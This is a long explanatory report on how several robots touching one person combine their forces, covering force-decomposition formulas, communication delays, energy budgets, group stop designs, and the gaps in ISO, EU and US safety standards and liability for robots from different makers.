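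At 0.48 metres per second, a robot that stops 0.1 seconds after its partner travels almost 5 cm further. With the arm stiffness from the earlier example, the extra travel would compress a rigid panel with a force of about 240 N, unless an arm yields or a robot slips first.

Nguyen and colleagues describe this kind of failure in a simulation of two HRP-2 humanoids. The follower started walking only after it felt the leader pull on the load. With the leader moving at just 0.1 metres per second, the 54 kg follower had to take its next step within about 0.72 seconds. It took about 1.3 seconds, and the leader fell.

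Robots that don't communicate have no link to lose, but they also can't tell each other why they have stopped. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the forces in a shared load may not show that a partner is blocked. In *HA-DiPO* (2026), two different four-legged robots, one with wheels on its legs, carried a rod together in a hardware test. One robot moved more slowly than commanded, and the controllers appeared to compensate by giving it higher speed commands. This helps if the robot is merely sluggish, but the same response could make it push harder against a person in its way.

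A communication link helps only if the robots also keep the right distance from each other. Nguyen and colleagues report that two small humanoids carrying a stretcher exchanged data 100 times a second and matched their steps to within about 5 milliseconds. The robots still drifted out of position and fell after an average of 15.5 seconds.

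## Measuring and capping the total force on a person

To cap the total force on a person, a controller has to combine several contact forces into one number it can compare with a limit. The two simplest methods, adding the forces as vectors and adding their magnitudes, both fail. Suppose one robot pushes on a person's chest with 100 N while another pushes on their back with 80 N. Together they squeeze the person with 80 N, and the other 20 N pushes the person backward. The vector sum is 20 N, which leaves out the squeezing. The sum of the magnitudes is 180 N, which is more than the force at any point in the trunk.

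### Splitting the forces into net and squeeze parts

Engineers who study robots that carry things together have a formula for this split. For two contacts along one line, Donner, Endo and Buss, in *Physically Plausible Wrench Decomposition for Multi-effector Object Manipulation*, calculate the squeeze force as

s = ½(|f₁| + |f₂| − |f₁ + f₂|)

where a force is positive in one direction and negative in the other. With f₁ = 100 N and f₂ = −80 N, this gives ½(100 + 80 − 20), or 80 N. Of the first robot's 100 N, 80 N cancels against the second robot and 20 N moves the person. All of the second robot's 80 N goes into squeezing. If both robots push the same way, s is zero.

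An older method, based on a matrix pseudoinverse, assumes that the robots contribute equally to the net force. If one robot pushes a person with 100 N and a second pushes from the opposite side with 80 N, the method attributes half of the 20 N net force to each robot. It then gives a squeeze force of 90 N, although the second robot pushes with only 80 N. If one robot pushed with 100 N and nothing touched the other side, the method would still give a squeeze force of 50 N. Donner and colleagues rule out such results by requiring that the squeeze part of each contact force never exceed the force the robot applies in that direction.

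With more than two contacts, engineers have to choose among several ways to split the forces. *Internal Force Analysis and Load Distribution for Cooperative Multi-Robot Manipulation* (2015) showed that there is more than one way to share a load without squeezing it. Donner and colleagues choose the split that needs the smallest forces and torques to produce the observed motion. The subject is still unsettled. *A Generalized Theory of Load Distribution in Redundantly-actuated Robotic Systems* (2026) corrects errors in earlier algorithms, and *Interaction Forces and Internal Loads in Parallel Manipulators with Actuation Redundancy* (2026) points out that researchers often confuse the forces at the contacts with the loads inside the object.

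Applying the two-robot rule separately to each axis doesn't solve the problem because the result depends on how the axes are oriented, as Shaw, Cordon and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decomposition of Interaction Force for Multi-Agent Co-Manipulation*. Suppose two robots each push with 100 N, at right angles to each other. If the axes line up with the pushes, the squeeze force is zero. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same pushes oppose each other along one axis with 71 N each.

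A safety cap can avoid this choice by using totals for each direction. Let P be the sum of the force components pushing one way along a line through the body, and N the sum of those pushing the other way. The net force along that line is the difference between P and N, and the squeeze force is the smaller of the two. If a wall stops the person from moving, the wall supplies the difference, and the squeeze force rises to the larger of the two totals, which is 100 N in the example.

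A cautious controller would therefore cap the larger total in every direction. It would not need to detect the wall, and it would not overestimate the force from a ring of robots. If three evenly spaced robots each push inward with 100 N, the magnitudes add up to 300 N, but the largest total in any direction is 100 N. However, the controller would count two robots pushing a person from the same side as squeezing, even when nothing is behind the person.

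### From contact to response

A group cap requires five steps:

1. Each robot estimates the force at its own contact.
2. The robots establish which of them are touching the same person.
3. They convert their readings to a common clock and a common set of directions.
4. A rule compares the totals with the cap and determines which robots must give way.
5. All of those robots respond.

Robots can already estimate contact forces fairly well. *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a test in which a person pushed, pulled and tapped a moving Franka arm at several points. The arm estimated the forces without added sensors, with an average error of 0.665 newton-metres in joint torque. That error corresponds to about 1.3 N for a push half a metre from a joint and about 6.7 N for a push 10 cm away. The researchers compared the estimates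 with the arm's own torque readings, so the test would not reveal errors in those readings.

*FORGE* (2026) presents a similar estimator for a humanoid's arms. A program called a momentum observer compares the arms' actual momentum with the momentum that the motors and gravity should produce, and attributes the difference to outside forces. A correction trained on contact forces from a simulator then removes recurring errors, such as those from an imperfect model of the arms. Any contact that an arm estimator misses, such as one with the robot's torso, makes the estimate of the group's total force too low.

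It would be convenient if each robot could work out the state of the group by itself. Shaw and colleagues propose a method for people and robots carrying an object together that needs only a force sensor and an accelerometer at the robot's own grip. The acceleration reveals the direction of the net force, and the robot calculates how much of its own force f acts in that direction:

f∥ = (f · f_net / |f_net|²) f_net

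The method works with any number of partners, but it fails when a person is clamped and motionless. The net force is then zero, so it has no direction and the formula divides by zero. The method also attributes all vertical forces to gravity, so it would miss robots pressing down on somebody in bed. To detect clamping, the robots must exchange readings or use an outside sensor.

Robots have to know that they are touching the same person before they add up their force readings. The survey of networked humanoids by Nguyen and colleagues describes a system in which two robots track one person, but its designers did not specify what happens when the robots' estimates disagree. In doubtful cases, robots should assume there is only one person, because mistaking two people for one makes them push more gently than necessary, while mistaking one person for two can let the total force exceed the cap.

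The force readings also have to be taken at the same moment and expressed in the same coordinate frame. If a robot is moving at 0.1 metres per second into a chest that has a stiffness of 25 N/mm and can't recoil, a reading that is 20 milliseconds old can be 50 N too low. A common frame is harder to set up in a home than in a laboratory, where robots can use motion capture, as the pushing robots in *DNPush*, by Nguyen and colleagues, did to get their headings.

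Robots can add up their forces without a central computer. In *Distributed Estimation of State and Parameters in Multi-Agent Cooperative Load Manipulation* (2016), robots holding one load use a consensus algorithm. Each robot repeatedly combines its value with those of its neighbours until all the values approach the average. Multiplying the average force by the number of robots gives the net force. According to *Fully distributed cooperation for networked uncertain mobile manipulators* (2018), finding the squeeze part requires full information about every contact, so it is inherently centralised. The directional totals P and N avoid this problem because each is a simple sum, but reaching consensus still takes several rounds of messages.

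Neither of the closest existing systems measures or caps the robots' combined force on a person's body. In *Event-Triggered Distributed Variable Admittance Control for Human–Multi-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, Jahani Moghaddam and Arrichiello (2026) simulated up to four arms that carry an object and jointly estimate the force a person applies, without force sensors. In *Human Multi-Robot Physical Interaction*, Lippi and Marino (2021) simulated three mobile arms that follow a leader and limit the forces they exert against one another through their load.

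How much each robot should reduce its force depends on what it is doing. If two robots push on the chest with 90 N each, the total is 180 N, and both could reduce their force by 22% to reach the 140 N limit. But if one of them is keeping the person upright, the other should make the whole reduction. Force readings don't show what each robot is doing, so the robots also have to tell each other their roles.

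### The cost of delay

If a robot approaches at speed v for a time t before it responds, tissue of stiffness k pushes back with an additional force of

ΔF = kvt

At 0.1 metres per second, a robot travels 5 mm in 50 milliseconds. With a stiffness of 25 N/mm, that adds 125 N, almost the whole 140 N limit for slow pressing on the chest.

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (August 2026), Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens measured realistic delays. They had a Unitree G1 pick up and drop small cubes in a 3 by 1.5 m work cell. A light curtain, which detects anything that crosses its beams, guarded the open side. When something crossed it, a safety controller sent the robot a stop command by radio. The table applies the formula to two of their delays and two others. The last column gives the approach speed at which the delay would add no more than 14 N, a tenth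 of the chest limit.

| Source of delay | Delay (ms) | Added force at 0.1 m/s (N) | Speed that adds 14 N (mm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless link in the Siemens cell | 30–39 | 75–98 | 14–19 |
| Example above | 50 | 125 | 11 |
| One control cycle in *DNPush* | about 100 | 250 | 6 |
| Longest timeout for a lost link in the Siemens cell | 192 | 480 | 3 |

These figures assume that the robot keeps advancing and the chest cannot recoil. A robot's own force cap would normally stop it much sooner. These individual caps still apply while the robots wait for a message, so three robots capped at 100 N each cannot press with more than about 300 N in total, apart from the force of any impact. A cap on the total adds no protection until the message arrives.

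Reacting at a lower total force helps only a little. With a 50 ms delay and an approach speed of 0.1 metres per second, the group would have to send its command when the total reached 15 N to keep it from passing 140 N before the robots responded. Such a low threshold would interrupt almost any useful contact. Robots near a person therefore have to move very slowly or agree on their limits before they touch anyone.

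### Five designs for a group cap

The table lists five designs that could limit a group's total force. Engineers have built parts of all five, but the versions that would protect a person from a group are still proposals.

| Design | What engineers have built or simulated | What remains a proposal | Robots from different makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the limit by the number of robots | Adjustable force caps on one robot | Changing the caps as robots come and go | Works if every maker lets the owner set the cap |
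| Let one robot touch a person at a time | Reservations for tasks and spaces | Reserving a person | Needs a common reservation system |
| Share an energy budget | Budgets for one robot and for two linked systems | One budget for all contacts with a person | Needs a common way of counting energy |
| Use sensors in the room | A light curtain that stops one humanoid | Measuring the total force on a person | Needs only a common stop command |
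| Fall back to low force when the link fails | A standstill after link loss, and low-force control, on separate systems | Combining the two for a group | Each maker can build it in independently |

The simplest design divides the force limit equally among the robots. The 140 N chest limit leaves 70 N each for two robots, 47 N each for three and 28 N each for five. Two robots on opposite sides lose half their permitted force unnecessarily, because opposing pushes don't add together. Detecting contact also gets harder. If three robots each register contact only at the common threshold of 50 N, they could together press with almost 150 N before any of them detected it.

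Robots can already change their force caps while they work. Lu and colleagues, whose humanoid gives gentle hugs, changed its force threshold every five seconds during training and gave the controller the current threshold. An operator could use the same input to lower every robot's cap when another robot approaches, but the robots already there would all have to confirm the change before the new one touched the person.

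Allowing only one robot to touch a person at a time would keep the robots' forces from adding up. Nguyen and colleagues call this kind of rule "exclusion" and describe its use for tasks, tools and spaces such as a narrow aisle. For people, it would prevent most planned joint contacts but not accidental ones. A robot without permission to touch the person could still be standing behind them and act as a support, so it would have to keep its distance and retreat if touched. The rule would also prevent two robots from helping somebody too heavy for one.

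### Sharing an energy budget

An energy budget limits how much work robots can do on a person's body. In the collision model, the transient limit of 280 N at the chest corresponds to 1.57 joules. If two robots each put 1.57 joules into the same patch of tissue at once, the force rises to 396 N, because force grows with the square root of energy. With a shared budget of 1.57 joules, the peak force stays at 280 N however many robots are involved.

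*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* shows how to limit the kinetic energy of one robot. The energy tank is a number in the robot's software. As the motors speed the robot up, the controller subtracts the energy they supply from the tank, so the robot's kinetic energy and the energy left in the tank add up to a constant. When the tank is nearly empty, the controller reduces the motor force but keeps its direction. The researchers tested this in simulation.

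Saqib, Andrade Chavez and Charbonneau (2026), in *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, tested a different energy limit on TALOS, a real humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics. Their controller counts the energy of motion and the energy stored when a joint is away from its target, as in a stretched spring. It makes the joints softer as the total approaches the limit. For simplicity, Saqib and colleagues divide the energy budget equally among the joints. Dividing a budget equally among several robots would be just as simple, but a robot that needed more energy could not use what another left over.

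Robots could instead pass energy to one another. In *Passivity-based control for haptic teleoperation of a legged manipulator* (2021), a hand-held control device and a distant robot each have a tank and exchange energy over a delayed link. Each may send only energy already in its tank. If a robot subtracts energy from its tank before sending it, a delayed or lost message leaves the group with too little energy rather than too much. This is safer than sending force readings, which become dangerous when out of date.

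*Passivity-Based Decentralized Control of Multi-Robot Systems With Delays Using Control Barrier Functions* (2019) presents a controller for teams of robots that coordinate over delayed links, for example to meet at one place or form a shape. Like the energy-tank methods, it relies on passivity, which means that a system never gives out more energy than it has stored or received.

Passivity alone does not make contact safe. *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems* (2022) warns that a robot with a full tank may release all of its energy in a very short time. The energy budget therefore has to be small enough for the body part being touched to withstand all of it at once. An energy of 0.39 joules corresponds to a force of 140 N at the chest, but about 240 N at the hand, where the tissue is three times as stiff. Saqib and colleagues leave gravity out of their energy total because the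 controller compensates for it. A robot that falls on someone could exceed such a budget without its motors doing any work.

### Sensors in the room and low-force defaults

Room sensors do not depend on what each robot reports, so they are attractive when robots come from different makers. *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017) describes a step toward this approach. A 3D scanner located the points where a person touched a mobile platform, and torque sensors measured the net force on the platform. Software used both measurements to estimate the force at each point. The researchers checked the estimates with 10 N pulls on spring scales.

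A room system that combines positions with the net force cannot detect every squeeze, because equal and opposite pushes along one line cancel out. It would still need force readings from the robots or from something the person touches, such as a pressure-sensing mattress.

A light curtain avoids the problem by stopping the robot before contact, but it needs a lot of space. Ding and colleagues give a worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds, during which a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers almost 1.8 m. The individual delays add up to that figure only if the radio link works normally. With the full 192 ms timeout, they total about 1.27 seconds, and the person covers about 2 m. Many kitchens are too small for this, and a robot meant to help somebody stand up cannot stop whenever a person comes near.

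Falling back to low force requires the least cooperation, because each maker could build it in without knowing anything about the other robots. At Lu and colleagues' 15 N setting, the combined force of even nine robots would stay within the chest limit. But a robot has to detect that the link has failed, and until then it keeps its old cap. A robot that is lifting somebody also can't suddenly reduce its force to 15 N.

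A better version would make low force the default. A robot would need permission to push harder, and the permission would expire unless the group renewed it. A robot from an unfamiliar maker would stay at low force. Planned lifts would need longer permissions, so that the robots have time to lower the person before the permission expires.

### Stopping the group

A protective stop can leave a person clamped between two robots, so a group stop has to release the person as well as halt the robots.

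The robots have to release together. Suppose two robots squeeze a 75 kg person with 140 N each. If one lets go at once and the other keeps pushing, the person accelerates at about 1.9 m/s² toward the robot that let go. If both reduce their force at the same rate, the net force stays close to zero. Robots that are holding the person's weight instead have to keep supporting the person until they have lowered them onto something stable.

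Most industrial machines stop by cutting the power, and they are safe once they coast or brake to a standstill. A walking robot such as a humanoid would fall without power, so it is safe only while its motors, sensors and balance software keep working. Ding and colleagues call this problem the fail-passive gap.

In their cell, the G1 therefore responds to a stop command by coming to a balanced standstill, which takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds after it receives the command. The researchers also cut communication in four ways, such as turning off the wireless access point and disconnecting an antenna, with three trials of each. The robot stopped without falling in all 12 trials, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The researchers left a full set of stopping distances for a later study.

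A faster stop isn't always safer, because an abrupt halt may disturb the robot's balance more than the controller can correct. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to put that foot down before it can stand still. Ding and colleagues mention software that predicts whether a robot can still stop safely and intervenes before it loses that ability, but the predictions are probabilistic. No certified method yet covers how the robot carries out the stop.

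A group controller can tell a humanoid to stop, but the humanoid also has to balance and work out its footsteps on board. In simulations from Nguyen and colleagues' survey, a humanoid whose balance control ran entirely on a remote server tolerated a constant delay of only 3 milliseconds while walking. Moving the most urgent calculations onto the robot raised the limit to 25 milliseconds, which is still less than the 30 to 39 millisecond delay of the wireless link in the Siemens cell.

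These differences in stopping time matter when two humanoids are closing on a person. If both approach at 0.1 metres per second and one needs 0.7 seconds longer to stop, it could advance up to 7 cm further and may press the person against the robot that stopped first. Groups that mix humanoids with bolted-down arms are harder to coordinate, because an arm can lock its brakes immediately while a humanoid has to finish its step. A common stop command would have to specify the result, such as moving away from the person, and let each robot reach it in its own way.

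The rules for restarting can also keep someone trapped. In the Siemens cell, the robot is not allowed to move again after a stop until an operator acknowledges a manual reset. This prevents an unexpected restart, but a person clamped between two robots may be unable to reach the controls. The stop therefore has to include releasing the person before the system waits for a reset.

Ding and colleagues note that interrupting a robot while it is handling an object may leave the object in an uncertain state. Their robot was carrying a one-inch cube, which it could drop without harm, but robots lifting a person cannot safely drop them.

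## What safety certification assesses: the robot, the installation or the group

The scope of safety certification depends on where the robots work. In factories, the main robot standard applies to the whole installation, however many robots it contains, and an integrator has to assess it. In private homes, the standards mostly deal with one robot at a time, and there is usually no integrator.

The table lists the main standards for robots that work near people.

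| Standard | What it covers | Private homes? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | An industrial robot by itself | No | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 10218-2 | A whole industrial installation | No | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | Yes | 2014 edition; revision awaiting approval in June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that have to balance | No | Draft, due around May 2028 |
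| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Yes, with large exclusions | Second working draft, April 2026 |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots (US) | No | Third and last part published in 2026 |
| UL 3300 | Service, education and entertainment robots (US and Canada) | Yes | Published |

### How an assessment works

Standards are voluntary, but companies often have little choice about following them. ZDNet Korea reported that Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told a conference in early 2026 that the market enforces the standards because customers and regulators ask for certification.

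In the European Union, a maker must declare that a machine meets the legal safety requirements before selling it. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, lists several ways to show this. In internal production control, the maker does the assessment itself. In type-examination, an outside body examines a model, and in unit verification it examines one machine. A type-examination certificate applies to every robot of that model, whatever else is in the room with it. Unit verification could in principle cover an installation with several robots, but it would be impractical for every family that buys a second robot.

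Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues explain in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) that outside assessors typically review the design documents or source code, then test the machine. They also check whether each safety function is reliable enough. The required reliability depends on how severe an injury could be, how long people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they can avoid it. A second robot can make an injury more severe by adding force, and can make the hazard harder to avoid by blocking the way out. An assessor who considers one robot in open space may therefore accept a less reliable safety function than a group needs.

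Memmesheimer and colleagues point out that industrial standards assume that people know the risks of the workplace. The standards also consider harm to one person at a time, not to a group. Neither assumption holds in a public space, and the first doesn't hold in most homes.

### Factories: the robot and the application

The two parts of ISO 10218 divide the work between the robot's maker and the integrator. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) treats the robot as partly completed machinery, which the integrator still has to build into a working installation. The second part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers that installation, which ISO calls the robot application. The application includes the robot, the workpieces, the program and the supporting equipment.

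The first part adds a category for weak robots, called Class I. The Class I test measures the maximum force per manipulator, or arm. According to IBF Solutions, safety functions in these robots usually need only performance level b, while the default for a protective stop in an industrial application is level d. Level b requires fewer than ten dangerous failures per million hours, and level d requires fewer than one. A dangerous failure is one that would keep the safety function from working when needed.

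These allowances add up across a group. If five Class I robots each have a stop that just meets level b, one of the five stops could fail about once every 20,000 hours, or a little over two years of continuous operation. For a single robot, the figure is 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. A failed stop can injure someone only if they are in the way when it fails, but the example shows that the force and reliability of a group cannot be judged from those of one weak robot.

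An integrator would have to deal with this under the second part, where several headings refer to more than one robot. One covers operating modes in multi-robot applications, and two cover span of control, the set of machines that a control or an emergency stop affects. Others cover simultaneous motion and adjacent robot cells.

These headings show that the standard applies to installations with several robots, but not that it requires anyone to add up the robots' forces on a person. Simultaneous motion, for example, is listed under control functions, directly after control stations, so it probably concerns how somebody commands several robots at once.

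The heading on risk assessment for contacts between operators and "moving parts of the robot application" is more promising. If an application has two arms, both are moving parts, so an integrator who reads the heading literally should consider a worker whom both arms touch. The older definition of clamping in ISO/TS 15066 supports the same reading.

Suppose two arms work on a car door while a worker fits a cable between them. The integrator can check whether both arms can reach the worker's chest at the same time, and restrict their workspaces if they can. If the task requires both arms to be there, the integrator can measure their combined force by placing a stiff plate over the force gauge and having both arms press on it. To measure the force on a worker squeezed between the arms, the integrator can put the gauge between them. The integrator can run these checks because they know the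 layout, programs and settings of both robots.

Even in industry, ISO 10218-2 does not cover the mobility of robots on mobile platforms. If a fixed arm could press a worker against a mobile robot, the integrator has to combine the assessment of the arm with one under another standard, such as ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks. ISO 10218-2 also excludes healthcare and the lifting or transporting of people, so it does not cover two robots that lift a patient out of bed, although the building is a workplace run by an employer.

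### Mobile robots and humanoids at work

The American standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08, divides responsibility among three parties. Its first part is for makers and its second is for integrators. The third is for companies that use the robots in daily operations, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026). A factory that expands its fleet can look up who is responsible at each stage.

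Factories can also partly coordinate robots from different makers through VDA 5050, a German industry specification that lets one control system send orders to driverless vehicles of several brands. It standardises messages rather than safety, so a fleet can comply with no limit on its combined force. Robots from different makers would need a common message format like this before they could share a stop command or a force reading.

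Existing standards do not fully cover humanoids and other balancing robots used in industry. According to the proposal for a new ISO standard, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, ISO 3691-4 excludes these robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 does not apply to industrial settings.

The resulting draft, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers the robots themselves. ISO plans to develop a second part separately, covering their integration into applications. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the project, and Franklin expects publication around May 2028. If ISO divides the subject as it did in ISO 10218, the combined force of several humanoids will belong mainly in the second part. Makers could therefore have a finished standard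 for one balancing robot some time before integrators have one for a group.

Prather and Keller warn that standards organisations may produce conflicting requirements for humanoids unless they agree on how to classify these robots. They also say that helping an elderly person out of bed goes beyond the present standard for collaborative robots.

Rules about combined force could fit well in a general standard, because forces add up the same way in a factory and a bedroom. ISO has started drafting one, ISO 25874 (*Robotics — Safety requirements*), for requirements common to industrial and service robots. However, its draft scope excludes robots that ISO 10218 or ISO 13482 already covers, as well as transporting or lifting people. ISO listed it as a second working draft in April 2026, so the scope may still change.

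### Homes: the revision of ISO 13482

ISO 13482 is the most relevant international standard for a household humanoid. ISO put a draft revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), to a vote in autumn 2024 and registered a final draft in July 2025. In June 2026, ISO still listed the final draft as awaiting approval, so the 2014 edition remained current.

The 2024 draft has one heading explicitly about several robots, "Single command device for multiple robots". It is in a chapter on the user interface, beside a heading for the reverse case of several command devices. It seems to cover how a person gives commands, such as which robot responds when somebody presses a button. This matters for stopping a group, but it is a different problem from limiting the group's force.

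Another heading, on hazards from "unharmonized and uncoordinated motion", belongs to the chapter on wearable robots, such as powered leg braces, and does not concern groups of robots. The headings on collisions, physical contact and force control do not mention a second robot.

The draft's definitions also start from a single machine. They define a hazardous force as the force "of a point of a service robot" that creates an unacceptable risk. This wording allows a maker to assess the group but does not clearly require it. If two robots each press on somebody with 100 N, a maker can assess each point separately and find 100 N. But whether a risk is unacceptable depends on the circumstances, so the maker could equally conclude that 100 N is hazardous when another robot is already pressing.

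Similarly, an allowed contact is any contact with the robot that its manufacturer permits. A manufacturer can permit its robot to steady a person's back, but it cannot control what another company's robot does to the person's chest at the same time.

The draft's requirements apply to the manufacturer and the supplier. The draft also includes guidance on integration, installation and use, but an ordinary family buys a robot ready to work and does not hire an integrator.

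Robots in the same home can also fall under different standards. The draft excludes cleaning robots and lawn mowers, which have their own standards, unless the robot has another intended use that the draft covers. If a robot vacuum tripped someone, who then fell against a humanoid that vacuums and folds laundry, ISO 13482 would cover only the humanoid.

Experts can still assess a robot when no standard fits it well, as Memmesheimer and colleagues show. Between 2023 and 2025, their panel evaluated a robot that recommends books in a library, one that picks up litter in a park and one that sweeps a pedestrian underpass. Specialists in occupational safety and product certification adapted industrial tests to these places. Each robot was in a separate place, so the evaluation did not cover groups of robots.

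When the sweeping robot in the underpass turned at the end of its path, it left a passage about 60 cm wide beside the wall. Assessors can measure that gap because they know where the wall is and where the robot will turn. If a second robot could stop in the passage, they would also need to know that robot's route.

Memmesheimer and colleagues recommend considering combined hazards, such as a litter-picking robot that knocks over a charcoal grill and scatters embers. They conclude that assessors of different robots should share a procedure for choosing and documenting tests, always including safety, rather than a fixed set of tests. For groups of robots, the first step could be to identify which other machines are likely to be in the room.

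### European law

The EU's new Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers household robots as well as industrial ones. Its definition of machinery can include a group of robots, because it covers assemblies of machines that "are arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole" to achieve the same end.

If a company sells two robots as a pair for lifting people, with one controller for both, the pair fits this definition well, and the company has to assess it as one machine. Two robots that happen to be in the same kitchen do not fit the definition, because nobody has arranged them to work together.

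Robots that cooperate without a common controller are harder to classify. The two humanoids in Figure's bed-making video shared a goal, and one company made them and trained them for the task, so it arguably arranged them to function as a whole. If two robots from different makers learn to cooperate like this, they may achieve the same end although nobody arranged or controlled them as a unit.

If manufacturers design machines to work together, the Directive requires that the stop controls can also stop related equipment whose continued operation could be dangerous. The European edition of ISO 10218-2 links this requirement to the clauses on integrating robot cells, which include span of control. Because the requirement applies only to machines designed to work together, it does not give a person trapped between two unrelated robots a common stop button.

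If a machine meets a standard that the EU has listed, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts of ISO 10218:2025 to the list in September 2026. The same decision repeals the list on the day the Regulation replaces the Directive, less than five months later. After that, the presumption will apply only if the standards are listed under the Regulation.

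The September additions did not include a revised ISO 13482. Its 2024 draft has annexes relating it to both the Directive and the Regulation, so its drafters evidently intend it to support the Regulation. Certifico's *Regulation on machinery* (2026) notes that the EU amended the Regulation in July 2026 as part of a law simplifying its rules on artificial intelligence. The amendment concerns how the machinery and AI rules fit together, not the forces robots exert.

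The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, protects consumers where more specific laws don't. It requires companies to sell only safe products. When judging whether a product is safe, they must consider how it and other products could affect each other if people can reasonably be expected to use them together. They must also consider vulnerable users such as children and older people.

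This rule is the closest EU law comes to addressing two household robots from different makers, but it fits imperfectly. When one robot holds a person still and another presses on them, neither robot has damaged the other or changed how it works. A maker could argue that the rule is about products that interfere with each other, as when one device disrupts another's radio signal. The better argument is that the rule's purpose is to prevent danger to people, and the second robot changes the danger from the first robot's force.

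The European Commission explains that a product that meets a listed standard is presumed safe only for the risks that the standard covers. If a standard for household robots covers the force of one robot but not the combined force of several, a maker cannot rely on it as proof that the robot is safe in a group.

### The position in the United States

American law requires no approval before a company sells a household robot. The Consumer Product Safety Commission mostly acts after the sale. It can seek a recall, and companies must report to it when they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. A laboratory can certify a robot to UL 3300, but as in Europe, a product certificate covers a model, not the collection of machines in a home.

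This approach works better for a faulty robot than for a harmful combination of robots. If two robots injure somebody while each works as designed, the commission would have to decide whether one of them is defective for failing to allow for the other. It would also need enough reports to notice the pattern, and these might be split between two makers.

American employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. A3 has adopted the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 as a national standard, R15.06, which gives employers and integrators an accepted way to assess an installation. A care home is only partly covered, because its employer has duties to the staff but the industrial standard was not written for patients.

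### Two robots from different makers

Suppose a family owns a humanoid from one company and a wheeled robot with an arm from another. The father loses his balance while sitting on the edge of his bed, and both robots come to steady him. Each presses on his chest with 100 N while his back is against the headboard. The total is 200 N, which exceeds the adult limit of 140 N for slow pressing. Both makers have tested their robots and have the correct documentation.

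One answer is that makers' existing duties already cover the combined force of several robots. A maker has to consider the foreseeable use and misuse of its product, and a family that likes one robot may well buy another. The maker therefore has to allow for another machine that may press on the person, or stand behind them, at the same time, but it does not need to predict that machine's brand or model.

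This answer works well for clamping. Each maker can set its robot's speed and force as if the person could never move away, so the makers don't have to agree on anything.

A maker can also partly control joint lifting by programming its robot not to lift a wardrobe with a robot it doesn't recognise.

Forces from the same side are more difficult because the safe force for one robot depends on what the other robots' makers have assumed. If one maker allows 70 N on the chest to leave room for a second robot, but the other assumes its robot is alone and allows the full 140 N, the total is 210 N. Even if both makers plan for two robots, a family that adds a third with a cap of 70 N brings the total to 210 N again, which is unsafe even though each maker was careful.

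A maker might warn customers not to use its robot near other robots, but EU machinery law requires makers to reduce risks first through design and protective measures, and to use warnings for the risks that remain. Such a warning would also conflict with ordinary use and be easy to ignore, since people will not send one robot out of the bedroom each time another comes in.

The opposing answer is that nobody is responsible, because each maker's duty covers only its own product and the danger comes from two products acting together. A factory would have an integrator, who in this case would know that both robots can reach the bed, what forces they use and where the headboard is. In the home, the family knows where the bed is but not the forces, and each maker knows only the forces of its own robot.

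The law also can't easily treat the family as an integrator. The Machinery Regulation treats anyone who substantially modifies a machine as its manufacturer, but exempts private people who modify their own machines for their own use. Buying a second robot probably doesn't count as modifying the first anyway. It would be unreasonable to expect a family to own a force gauge and know how to use it.

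Software updates make the problem worse. Even if an expert tested the two robots together in January, an update in March could make one of them press much harder. Its maker would have to consider whether the update affects that robot's safety, but would have no reason to tell the other robot's maker, which may not know that the two robots share a home.

After an injury, a court could still hold one or both makers liable. Each could argue that its robot stayed within the accepted limit and that the other robot caused the excess force. Timestamped force records from both robots would help settle this if the clocks were synchronized and both companies had kept the data. Liability gives makers a reason to plan for other robots, but it does not give them a test to apply before an accident.

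The claim that nobody is responsible goes too far as a statement about the law, because a second robot in a home is foreseeable and will become more so as sales grow. But the claim is largely right about assessment, because no one has both the task of examining that particular pair of robots and the information needed to do it.

Some households will have an obvious candidate for the job. If both robots come from one maker, that company knows their forces, can update them together and may be able to detect that they share a home. A care provider that brings robots into a client's house, or a shop that installs them, could act much as an integrator does. A family that buys two robots online has no such candidate.

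For such families, a common rule for makers would be more practical than assessing every home. ISO 13482 could require makers to treat another robot as a possible support and to reserve a fixed share of each force limit for other machines. According to Franklin, ISO reviews its standards at least every five years. If ISO publishes the revision in 2027 without such a rule, the next scheduled review could come as late as 2032.
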